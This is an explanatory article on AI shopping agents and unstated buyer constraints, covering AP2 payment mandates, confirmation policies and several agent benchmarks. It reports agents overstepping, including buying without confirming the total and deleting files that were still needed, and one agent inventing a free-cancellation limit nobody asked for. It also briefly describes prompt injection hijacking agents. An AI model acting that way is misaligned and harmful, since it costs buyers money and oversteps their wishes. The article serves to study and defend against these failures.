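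The experiment's wording probably made participants more lenient. In Barrett's version, which the blog Notice & Comment quotes, the parent hands over the card and separately says to make sure the children have fun. In the experiment, the parent says, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." This is an instruction to spend money, which would explain why so many participants objected when the babysitter didn't. They also knew that the weekend had gone well, saw no prices, and weren't paying.

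"Book me a cheap flight" is narrower than "make sure the kids have fun", so these percentages don't carry over to flight D. They do suggest that many buyers might accept that an agent followed the instruction by booking flight A for $129, but still think fourteen hours of travel was a foolish choice. So an agent with authority to buy something still has to consider whether the buyer would want it.

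### Recording the limits in a payment system

Some payment systems check the buyer's limits outside the model, because a model may fail to consult the buyer or may misread a total. One such system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2.

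The buyer's permission takes the form of *mandates*, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be *open*, meaning that it contains conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning that it approves one specific order. (Older descriptions of AP2 use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.)

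| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The finished order and its price | Conditions that a later order must meet |
| Who signs the final order | The buyer | The agent, using a key that the buyer's signed conditions identify |
| What the merchant checks | That the order matches the one the buyer approved | That the order meets the buyer's conditions |

When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. The buyer then sees the order on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. This would have addressed the problem with Operator's total, because Fowler would have seen the merchant's $31.43 instead of the agent's $19.68.

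If the buyer will be absent, the agent first has to tell the buyer what it thinks it should buy. Once the buyer approves the conditions for the purchase, the agent can later complete an order that meets them without asking again. The merchant and the payment companies have to check the order against the conditions and refuse it if it doesn't meet all of them. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the buyer's needs, perhaps because the request doesn't name a specific product, can require the buyer to come back and confirm.

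The conditions can include a maximum payment, permitted shops, acceptable products and their quantities, a range of dates, and a schedule for repeat purchases with a total budget. A coffee buyer could approve one bag of X or Y a month, at no more than $15 a payment and $180 a year. The maximum applies to the final charge, so a $12 bag with $6 of shipping would exceed the $15 limit. Fowler's eggs would also have exceeded a $20 limit, even though an agent that checked its own figure of $19.68 would have approved them.

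Many of the conditions a buyer might leave unstated have no field of their own among AP2's standard constraints.

| What the buyer wants | Can a standard AP2 condition express it? |
|---|---|
| Pay no more than $200 in total | Yes |
| Use one of two airlines | Yes |
| Buy one ticket and not two | Yes |
| Have no more than one connection | Only by listing every acceptable flight |
| Arrive before noon | Only by listing every acceptable flight |
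| Buy X when it costs about the same as Y | No, because acceptable products have no order of preference |

A $200 limit doesn't exclude flight A, which costs $129. The buyer could exclude it by listing B and C as the only acceptable flights, but would then have to know what is for sale before leaving the purchase to the agent. The same problem arises in one of AP2's examples, where a fan asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A mandate can easily include the price limit, but "close" has to be turned into a list of seats or left to the agent's judgment.

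Developers can add new kinds of condition to AP2, so a travel company could define one for the number of connections, but somebody has to realise that the number matters. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how the agent works out what the buyer wants, so the buyer may sign a mandate that records a misunderstanding. A buyer who has never considered fourteen-hour itineraries may read "Boston, Friday, under $200" on the approval screen and see nothing wrong.

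The signed record could even make that buyer's complaint harder to win. AP2's mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, and this one would show that the buyer approved any Friday flight under $200. When the agent repeats the request back to the buyer, it should therefore mention important features the mandate leaves out, such as travel time.

A mandate is best at limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which hidden text on a web page gives an agent new instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could use a $15 coffee mandate to buy the worse of two approved coffees, but not to buy a television.

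### When shopping agents ask for confirmation

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, in July 2025, it kept Operator's basic rule, saying that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases. In November 2025, Google announced a checkout feature that tracks a product's price and buys the product once the buyer has confirmed the purchase and delivery details. The same month, Amazon gave its shopping assistant, Rufus, an auto-buy option that orders a product without asking again when the price falls to a level the buyer has set.

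These were the rules at launch, and a company can change them with a software update, so buyers should check an agent's current settings before giving it access to a saved card.

Amazon's option is less risky than it may sound because the buyer has already picked the product. The agent mainly has to decide when to buy, and the buyer has set the price at which it should. An agent with permission to buy "a cheap flight" under $200 has to decide much more, including how long the buyer will spend travelling. Buyers can reasonably let an agent buy without confirmation if the permission leaves few gaps for it to fill.

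A confirmation request also has to include the facts that would change the buyer's mind. A buyer might quickly approve "Buy flight to Boston, $129?" but would probably hesitate if the request added that the trip takes 14 hours and has two connections. Preparing these details can also help the agent correct its own mistakes. When Fowler asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, it misread a $13 discount as a price of $13 a month. After he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, it gave the right total and found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

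### Purchases the buyer can undo

If a buyer can cheaply reverse a purchase, a wrong guess does less harm and the agent has less reason to check with them first. For example, a US Department of Transportation rule dating from 2011 requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule applies only to bookings made at least a week before departure, and it doesn't bind online travel agencies.

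Suppose the buyer wants to fly to Boston on October 30, more than three weeks away, and there is a 5% chance that B is the wrong flight. If the buyer couldn't cancel, the expected loss would be 5% of $189, or $9.45, and the agent should ask first, at a cost of $2.92. But if the buyer can cancel free of charge and has an 80% chance of noticing the mistake within a day, the expected loss is

0.05 × 0.20 × $189 = $1.89

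The agent can now buy the ticket directly from the airline and tell the buyer afterwards. This is better than asking first only if the buyer has at least about a 69% chance of noticing a mistake.

The rule doesn't help with a flight this Friday, because it is less than a week away. If the buyer might have meant the following Friday, the agent should ask before it pays, because the buyer can't cancel a flight on the more likely date for free.

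A refundable fare gives the buyer longer to change their mind, but D costs $223 more than B, which is far too much to pay to avoid an expected loss of $9.45. An agent could buy D to secure a seat while it waits for an answer, then cancel it and buy B. However, that would put $412 on the card of someone who asked for a cheap flight, and B might cost more by the time the buyer replied. The agent should do this only if the buyer has agreed in advance.

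Shops may refuse to take back coffee, but the agent can limit the loss from a mistake by buying less. If it buys one $12 bag of Y instead of a six-bag bundle, the buyer can switch back to X next month.

### Reporting what the agent assumed

A short report lets the buyer correct a mistake while it is still cheap to fix. For the October trip, the agent might write, "I booked the 2.5-hour nonstop to Boston on October 30 for $189, including all fees. I assumed you'd rather pay $60 more than travel for 14 hours. You can cancel for free until 3 p.m. tomorrow."

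The agent's report to the buyer should include the seller's final total, the deadline for cancelling, and any assumption that could have affected what it bought. It should leave out obvious assumptions, because a long list of them would make the buyer less likely to read the important one.

Because the report mentions flight A, which is cheaper but longer, a student who would have preferred it can cancel B and take A instead. The agent can also give somewhat more weight to a buyer's silence if the buyer has seen the alternative.

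### Would constant confirmation defeat the purpose?

Fowler complained that Operator constantly paused to ask him for information, such as the login for his internet account, and called this one of its biggest limitations. Buyers who are interrupted at every step might as well do the shopping themselves. Yet Operator failed to pause before the one action that cost Fowler money, so the number of interruptions was a poor measure of how well it protected him.

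A rough calculation supports part of the complaint. Suppose a household makes 100 purchases a year through an agent, and each request for confirmation takes $2.92 worth of the buyer's time. Eighty are repeat orders, each with a 1% chance of a $10 mistake. The other twenty are new or unusual, each with a 10% chance of a $60 mistake. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the buyer catches every mistake.

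| Purchases to confirm | Cost of the buyer's time | Mistakes avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $292 | $128 | −$164 |
| Only the 20 unusual ones | $58 | $120 | +$62 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Confirming only the unusual purchases works best in this example, followed by confirming none and then confirming all of them. The comparison would change if the buyer needed only a few seconds to tap "yes". But buyers who approve purchases that quickly also catch fewer mistakes, because someone who has approved forty correct coffee orders probably won't read the forty-first very carefully.

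The buyer could give standing permission for a monthly coffee order, with a limit on each payment and on the year's total. The agent would ask about a price outside the usual range, a product the buyer has never bought, or an expensive purchase that the buyer can't undo. A payment system should enforce the limits, since the agent may not notice that an order is unusual or may get the total wrong.

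A standing permission should not cover a request like Fowler's. He had asked for a search, and an agent that stopped at the checkout and showed him the total would have completed it.

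## Testing whether an agent respects unstated constraints

Unstated constraints are harder to test than stated ones because the tester needs a right answer about something the buyer never said. A $20 spending limit is easy to test by giving the agent a hundred shopping tasks and counting the orders that cost more. But if an agent books a fourteen-hour flight for someone who asked for "a cheap flight to Boston on Friday", the tester can mark this as a mistake only by assuming that the buyer would have refused it.

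The tester could ask the buyer about a constraint, but the question can affect the result. If the tester asks "Would you travel for fourteen hours?" before the buyer writes the request, the buyer will probably mention travel time in it, so the constraint is no longer unstated. If the tester asks after the purchase, the buyer may object to a journey they would otherwise have accepted, because the question makes it sound bad.

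Some tests, such as WebMall, avoid the difficulty by scoring only the conditions the user states, so an agent can do well on them and still book flight A.

### Ways to establish the right answer

| Source of the right answer | What the tester does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A target product | Picks a product, then writes a request that fits it | The buyer might have been just as happy with another product |
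| A written persona | Describes a buyer and lists what such a buyer needs | Real people who fit the description may need other things |
| Expert agreement | Keeps a requirement only if several reviewers accept it | The reviewers may share assumptions that buyers don't |
| A simulated user | Has a language model play the buyer | The model may invent requirements or forget them |
| Real buyers | Uses their purchases, ratings or returns | The buyers never saw most of the alternatives |

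Any of these methods may also produce a requirement that nobody could have inferred, like some of the restrictions that Huang and colleagues deleted from the instructions in AM-Bench. A fair test needs either a constraint that nearly all buyers share or a clue the agent can find, such as a meeting in the calendar.

Testers who use personas can build their assumptions into the answers. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of trip planning, derives a traveller's needs from labels such as "with children" or "elderly travelers", each of which has a fixed list of suitable facilities. The researchers also listed nineteen pairs of labels that supposedly could not apply to the same trip. They dropped the list after an audit found, for every pair, thousands of places that suited both labels. Several pairs also relied on stereotypes about age or disability.

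Simulated users make different mistakes. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), another travel test, had GPT-5 play the traveller, and people checked 198 of its messages from 45 conversations. In 6.1% of the messages, GPT-5 mentioned a requirement or preference that wasn't in its script, and in 4.0% it failed to reveal a requirement as instructed. With more than four messages per conversation, about a quarter of the conversations would contain an invented requirement or preference if the errors were independent. An agent could then lose points whether it followed the script or the simulated traveller.

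Real buyers don't follow scripts, but studying them is slow and expensive. Their satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of the agent's choice, because they may never learn of a better offer. None of the six tests described below asked real people whether they would keep what the agent chose.

### Requirements in a request, a profile and a conversation

The most detailed of these tests for shopping is *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), from researchers at the online marketplace Shopee. Each of its 662 tasks uses the features of a real Amazon product as requirements. On average, the request contains six of a task's ten requirements, the shopper's saved profile contains two, and the agent can learn the last two only by asking the right questions. The agent has up to 100 steps to search a catalogue of 3.7 million products, mostly electronics and related goods, and recommend exactly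 one. It succeeds if it picks the original product or another that meets every requirement.

In one task, the shopper wants a wireless charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro-USB. According to the profile, the charger should also be black and work with smartphones. If the agent asks about ratings, a scripted shopper answers that the charger needs at least 3.5 stars. If the agent asks about the connection, the shopper answers that it must use USB.

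| Model | Tasks correct | Requirements met, from the request | From the profile | From answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
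| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Every model met more of the requirements in the request than in the other two places. Almost all the models opened the profile, so they had usually seen the information there but failed to act on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 got the most tasks right, even though GPT-5.4 met more requirements overall (81.0% against 76.6%). Opus 4.6 finished only 84.6% of its tasks, in some cases because it used up its 100 steps, and a task without a recommendation counts as a failure. It got about 67% of its finished tasks right, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4, although the unfinished tasks may have been harder.

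GPT-5.4's failures were usually closer to buying the wrong charger than to buying the right one in the wrong colour. If it met every requirement in the tasks it got right, it must have met only about 64% in the others, so the average failure missed three or four requirements out of ten.

### Indirect wording

Accuracy fell steeply when the request described more of the requirements indirectly, as with the trapezoidal connector. Du and colleagues averaged the results of all seven models:

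| Indirectly worded requirements in the request | Tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 215 | 51.8% |
| Two | 335 | 36.1% |
| Three or more | 112 | 27.2% |

Longer lists of requirements don't explain the fall, since average accuracy was 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and 43.4% on tasks with eleven or more. However, tasks with more indirect wording may also have been harder in other ways.

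The shopper did express the requirements that Du and colleagues call implicit, but in indirect wording. A model that knows what a micro-USB plug looks like can translate "trapezoidal" and search for the right term. The request for the Boston flight, by contrast, doesn't mention connections at all. The fall from 51.8% to 27.2% is therefore good evidence that models struggle to interpret indirect wording, but much weaker evidence about whether they notice what a request leaves out.

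The agents' instructions also gave them help that real buyers rarely give, leaving them little to notice on their own. The instructions listed the request, the profile and follow-up questions as the three sources of requirements, told the agent to consult all of them, and warned that missing a single attribute would make the whole answer wrong.

### Asking early or searching first

The GPT models asked the shopper questions early and searched relatively little, while Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 searched first and asked questions in only 10% to 20% of tasks.

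| Model | Searches per task | Questions per task | Average point of the first question | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6% of the way through | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 18% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 50% | 84.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.4, which asked questions in every task, met 70.9% of the requirements that only a question can reveal. Opus 4.6, which seldom asked, met almost as many (68.6%). An agent can evidently meet many of these requirements without learning what they are. Some, such as a rating of at least 3.5 stars, are true of many products. And if the request and the profile are specific enough to identify the original product, that product will meet the remaining requirements anyway.

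GPT-5.4's successful search for the charger shows both effects. It asked five questions and learned only the minimum rating, yet the charger it recommended also met the USB requirement. It had asked whether the charger should use micro-USB or USB-C, but got no useful answer because the scripted shopper responds only to certain trigger words, such as "port" or "cable". It learned the minimum rating by accident, when it asked whether reviews should mention charging a phone upright. Du and colleagues found that only 3.7% of the 651 well-aimed questions they checked failed to get the answer they should have, but the test is still a poor measure of whether asking questions helps.

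Starting from a product also produces strange requirements. The shopper who wants the charger asks for one that works "on the 2-COIN operating system", a phrase copied from an apparent error in Amazon's data. Du and colleagues kept such errors so that they could check every answer against the catalogue. They also scored a preference for black as strictly as compatibility with the buyer's phone, although many buyers would take a white charger for a few dollars less.

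Of the 1,838 correct recommendations in the study, 95.5% were the original product, so the lists of requirements allowed few alternatives. As with CoShop's single target items, real buyers might have accepted many others, so 57.1% is probably too low an estimate of how often they would keep what Opus 4.6 chose. The detailed instructions bias the estimate upward, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

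### Constraints that the agent has to discover

The 205 phone tasks that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wrote for Implicit Intelligence come closer to testing a truly unstated constraint. In one of them, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch the sound to mono, because otherwise each listener hears only one stereo channel. The volume balance is far to one side, so the agent has to centre it. Changing to mono also pauses the podcast, so the agent has to press play again. The user doesn't mention these extra steps, but an agent that checks the settings can work them out.

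The tasks cover unstated goals (70 tasks), irreversible actions such as deletion (56), privacy (46) and accessibility (33). Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, following written rules for what each action does. The agent can't ask the user questions, and it passes a task only if it meets every criterion, typically three to five. Two experts had to agree with each task's writer that users would expect the unstated requirement and that an agent could discover it.

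GPT-5.2 Pro had the original paper's best score, 48.3%, and met an average of 72.7% of the criteria. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter looked at 156 partial failures in which the necessary information was available. Agents often acted without looking for it, as a shopping agent would if it read the fare in a list of flights and never opened the itinerary. They also often changed the main setting but not the others it depended on.

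Sirdeshmukh and Wetter later added more models to an online leaderboard:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high reasoning effort | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high reasoning effort | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so the order of the first five means little. GPT-5.4 is clearly behind them. The high reasoning setting made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 52.7% of the tasks without it.

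Even the highest-scoring models missed clues that a weaker model found. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six files were older than the 90-day retention limit, but two of those four were attached to unfinished reminders. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of the tasks overall, checked the reminders and kept the two files attached to them.

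### What the filter does to the score

The choice of tasks makes these percentages hard to interpret. A language model drafted each task, another tried it, and if the second succeeded, the first made the task harder. People then revised and reviewed the drafts. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other passed it completely.

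This filter removes the tasks that every model can do and those that none can. In each of the two hypothetical cases below, users make 1,000 requests, and a model succeeds at half of the requests that some models can do and others can't.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that every model handles | 900 | 50 |
| Requests that no model handles | 50 | 900 |
| Requests on which models differ | 50 | 50 |
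| True success rate | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Score after the filter | 50% | 50% |

An assistant that scores about 50% might therefore do what its user wants nearly always or almost never. Making the tasks harder until a model fails makes them less like everyday requests.

The filter distorts comparisons between models less, because they all face the same tasks. But the named models in the filter included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so some tasks were chosen partly because one of these models had failed them. Claude Opus 4.6 came later and didn't have this disadvantage, which may account for some of its lead over Opus 4.5's score of 39.5%.

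### Planning trips for simulated travellers

Travel tests are closer to the Boston flight. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated traveller who only hints at preferences. For instance, a traveller who wants a direct flight says that their schedule is packed and they like to keep transit time short. The agent can ask questions and search for flights, hotels, restaurants and cars. GPT-4o did best of 11 models, but when it could name only one option for each part of the trip, it chose a suitable one 36.1% of the time. GPT-4o also played the traveller, which may have helped it understand the hints.

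When the agents could name several options, GPT-4o's answers included a suitable one 72.5% of the time. Yet it uncovered only 15.1% of the traveller's preferences, compared with 27.3% when it could name only one. It found a suitable option more often because it had more guesses, but an agent buying a ticket has only one.

In COMPASS, the traveller eventually states every limit and what would make one trip better than another, such as a lower price or more wish-list items. The test therefore measures how well an agent uses preferences once it knows them. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, GPT-5 found a trip within the limits in 86.9% of tasks, but its choice was among the best 5% of acceptable trips in only 50.6%. An agent may stop searching too soon even when it knows exactly what the buyer wants.

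Qin and colleagues also describe a traveller who asked for the cheapest possible trip to Yellowstone. GPT-5 searched only for bookings with free cancellation, which the traveller hadn't asked for and which may have ruled out cheaper trips. A score based on price would show a slightly worse result, but not that the agent had made up a constraint.

Qi and colleagues scored TREK's itineraries with fixed rules instead of a language model. Of TREK's 800 tasks, 267 are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and give the right reason. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, met the traveller's unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had any. It passed each of the other checks, such as the budget and realistic travel times, at least 86.7% of the time. The request names the type of traveller, such as elderly people, and the agent has to infer which facilities they need. An itinerary can fail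 because the agent ignored those needs or because it had a different but reasonable idea of them.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how a trip would feel. It gave 18 models the profiles of travellers who changed their plans during conversations totalling 570 turns. Language models then played the traveller and rated each activity from 1 to 5 for things like fatigue and time pressure, though these ratings are only guesses at how a person would feel. The agents tended to produce itineraries that were possible but exhausting, like the fourteen-hour flight, and that didn't suit the traveller's profile. *Trip+* also records whether the agent was right to plan, ask a question or report that no solution exists, so an agent can't improve its score by asking all the time.

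### Comparing the scores

The best scores in EComAgentBench, Implicit Intelligence and TREK are all between 46% and 57%, but this similarity is a coincidence. The EComAgentBench score is the share of shoppers' products that a model identified, the Implicit Intelligence score is the share of deliberately difficult phone tasks that a model passed, and the TREK score is the share of trips with the facilities on a list, so an average of the three would have no clear meaning.

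Comparisons within a single test are more informative, since the model and the scoring stay the same. GPT-5.4's success rate was about 18 percentage points lower on requirements outside the request than on those in it, and GPT-5.6 did far worse on unstated needs than on anything else in TREK. PersonaTrail and AdaptArena found a similar weakness when the clues were in a user's browsing history. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that agents handle a buyer's wishes less well when the buyer leaves them out of the request.

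It is less clear how much of this comes from poor inference. COMPASS shows that agents also fall short when they know the preferences, so some of the failures in EComAgentBench would presumably remain if the request stated all ten requirements. Du and colleagues didn't test that. AM-Bench and AdaptArena gave agents the full information for comparison, and the agents did much better with it.

UserBench and COMPASS tested models from 2025 or earlier, and even GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have successors. The newer models probably search and plan better, but a buyer shouldn't assume that they are also better at respecting unstated constraints. On the Implicit Intelligence leaderboard, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks and its successor GPT-5.1 only 20.5%, a gap much too large to be chance. A developer who changes an agent's model therefore needs to test the agent again.

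### A procedure for testing an agent

A developer can run a useful test with ordinary requests and a fixed list of offers, such as the four Boston flights.

1. **Find out what buyers would reject.** Show the offers to 20 people who might plausibly type the request, and ask which ones they would send back. If 18 would reject flight A, buying it without further evidence is a violation. If 11 would, the request alone has no right answer, and the agent should look for a clue or ask.
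2. **Write each request twice.** The full version might be "Book the cheapest flight from Chicago to Boston this Friday that takes no more than six hours." The short version leaves out the limit on travel time. Run both several times, with the offers in a different order each time. If the agent breaks the limit in 5% of runs with the full version and 30% with the short one, the missing words account for 25 points, and the other 5 come from mistakes in searching or following instructions.
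3. **Change one hidden constraint at a time.** Keep the short request and the offers the same, and change only a clue about the buyer. One buyer's calendar shows a meeting in Boston at noon, and another's shows a free day. The buyer's past bookings, budget and home city should stay the same, or the tester won't know which change the agent responded to. Some buyers should have no objection to a long journey, so that an agent can't pass by always avoiding one.
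4. **Count three kinds of error separately.** A *violation* is a purchase that the buyer would reject. A *needless question* is one whose answer was already in the agent's records or could not have changed the purchase. A *wrongly assumed constraint* is a condition that the buyer doesn't have and that led the agent to pass over a better offer.

The reason for separate counts is clearest with agents that follow a simple rule. Suppose an agent gets 100 requests, half from buyers who value an hour of travel at $20 and half from buyers who value it at $3, and can tell the two groups apart by their past bookings. As before, a wrong purchase of A costs the buyer $170, a wrong purchase of B costs $25.50, and a question costs $2.92.

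| What the agent does | Violations | Needless questions | Wrongly assumed constraints | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys A | 50 | 0 | 0 | $85.00 |
| Always buys B | 0 | 0 | 50 | $12.75 |
| Always asks | 0 | 100 | 0 | $2.92 |
| Checks past bookings, then buys | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

If a test scored only the final purchase, the first two agents would each get 50%, although one costs its buyers almost seven times as much as the other. The last two would each get 100%, although one of them interrupts every buyer to ask for information it already has.

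The test also needs enough requests to measure the violation rate precisely. If an agent violates a constraint in 30 of 100 requests, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and reducing it to three takes roughly 900 requests. The developer should draw these from what buyers actually type, including requests that every agent handles correctly, such as "order more coffee" when brand X still costs $12. Leaving those out would understate how often the agent gets a purchase right.
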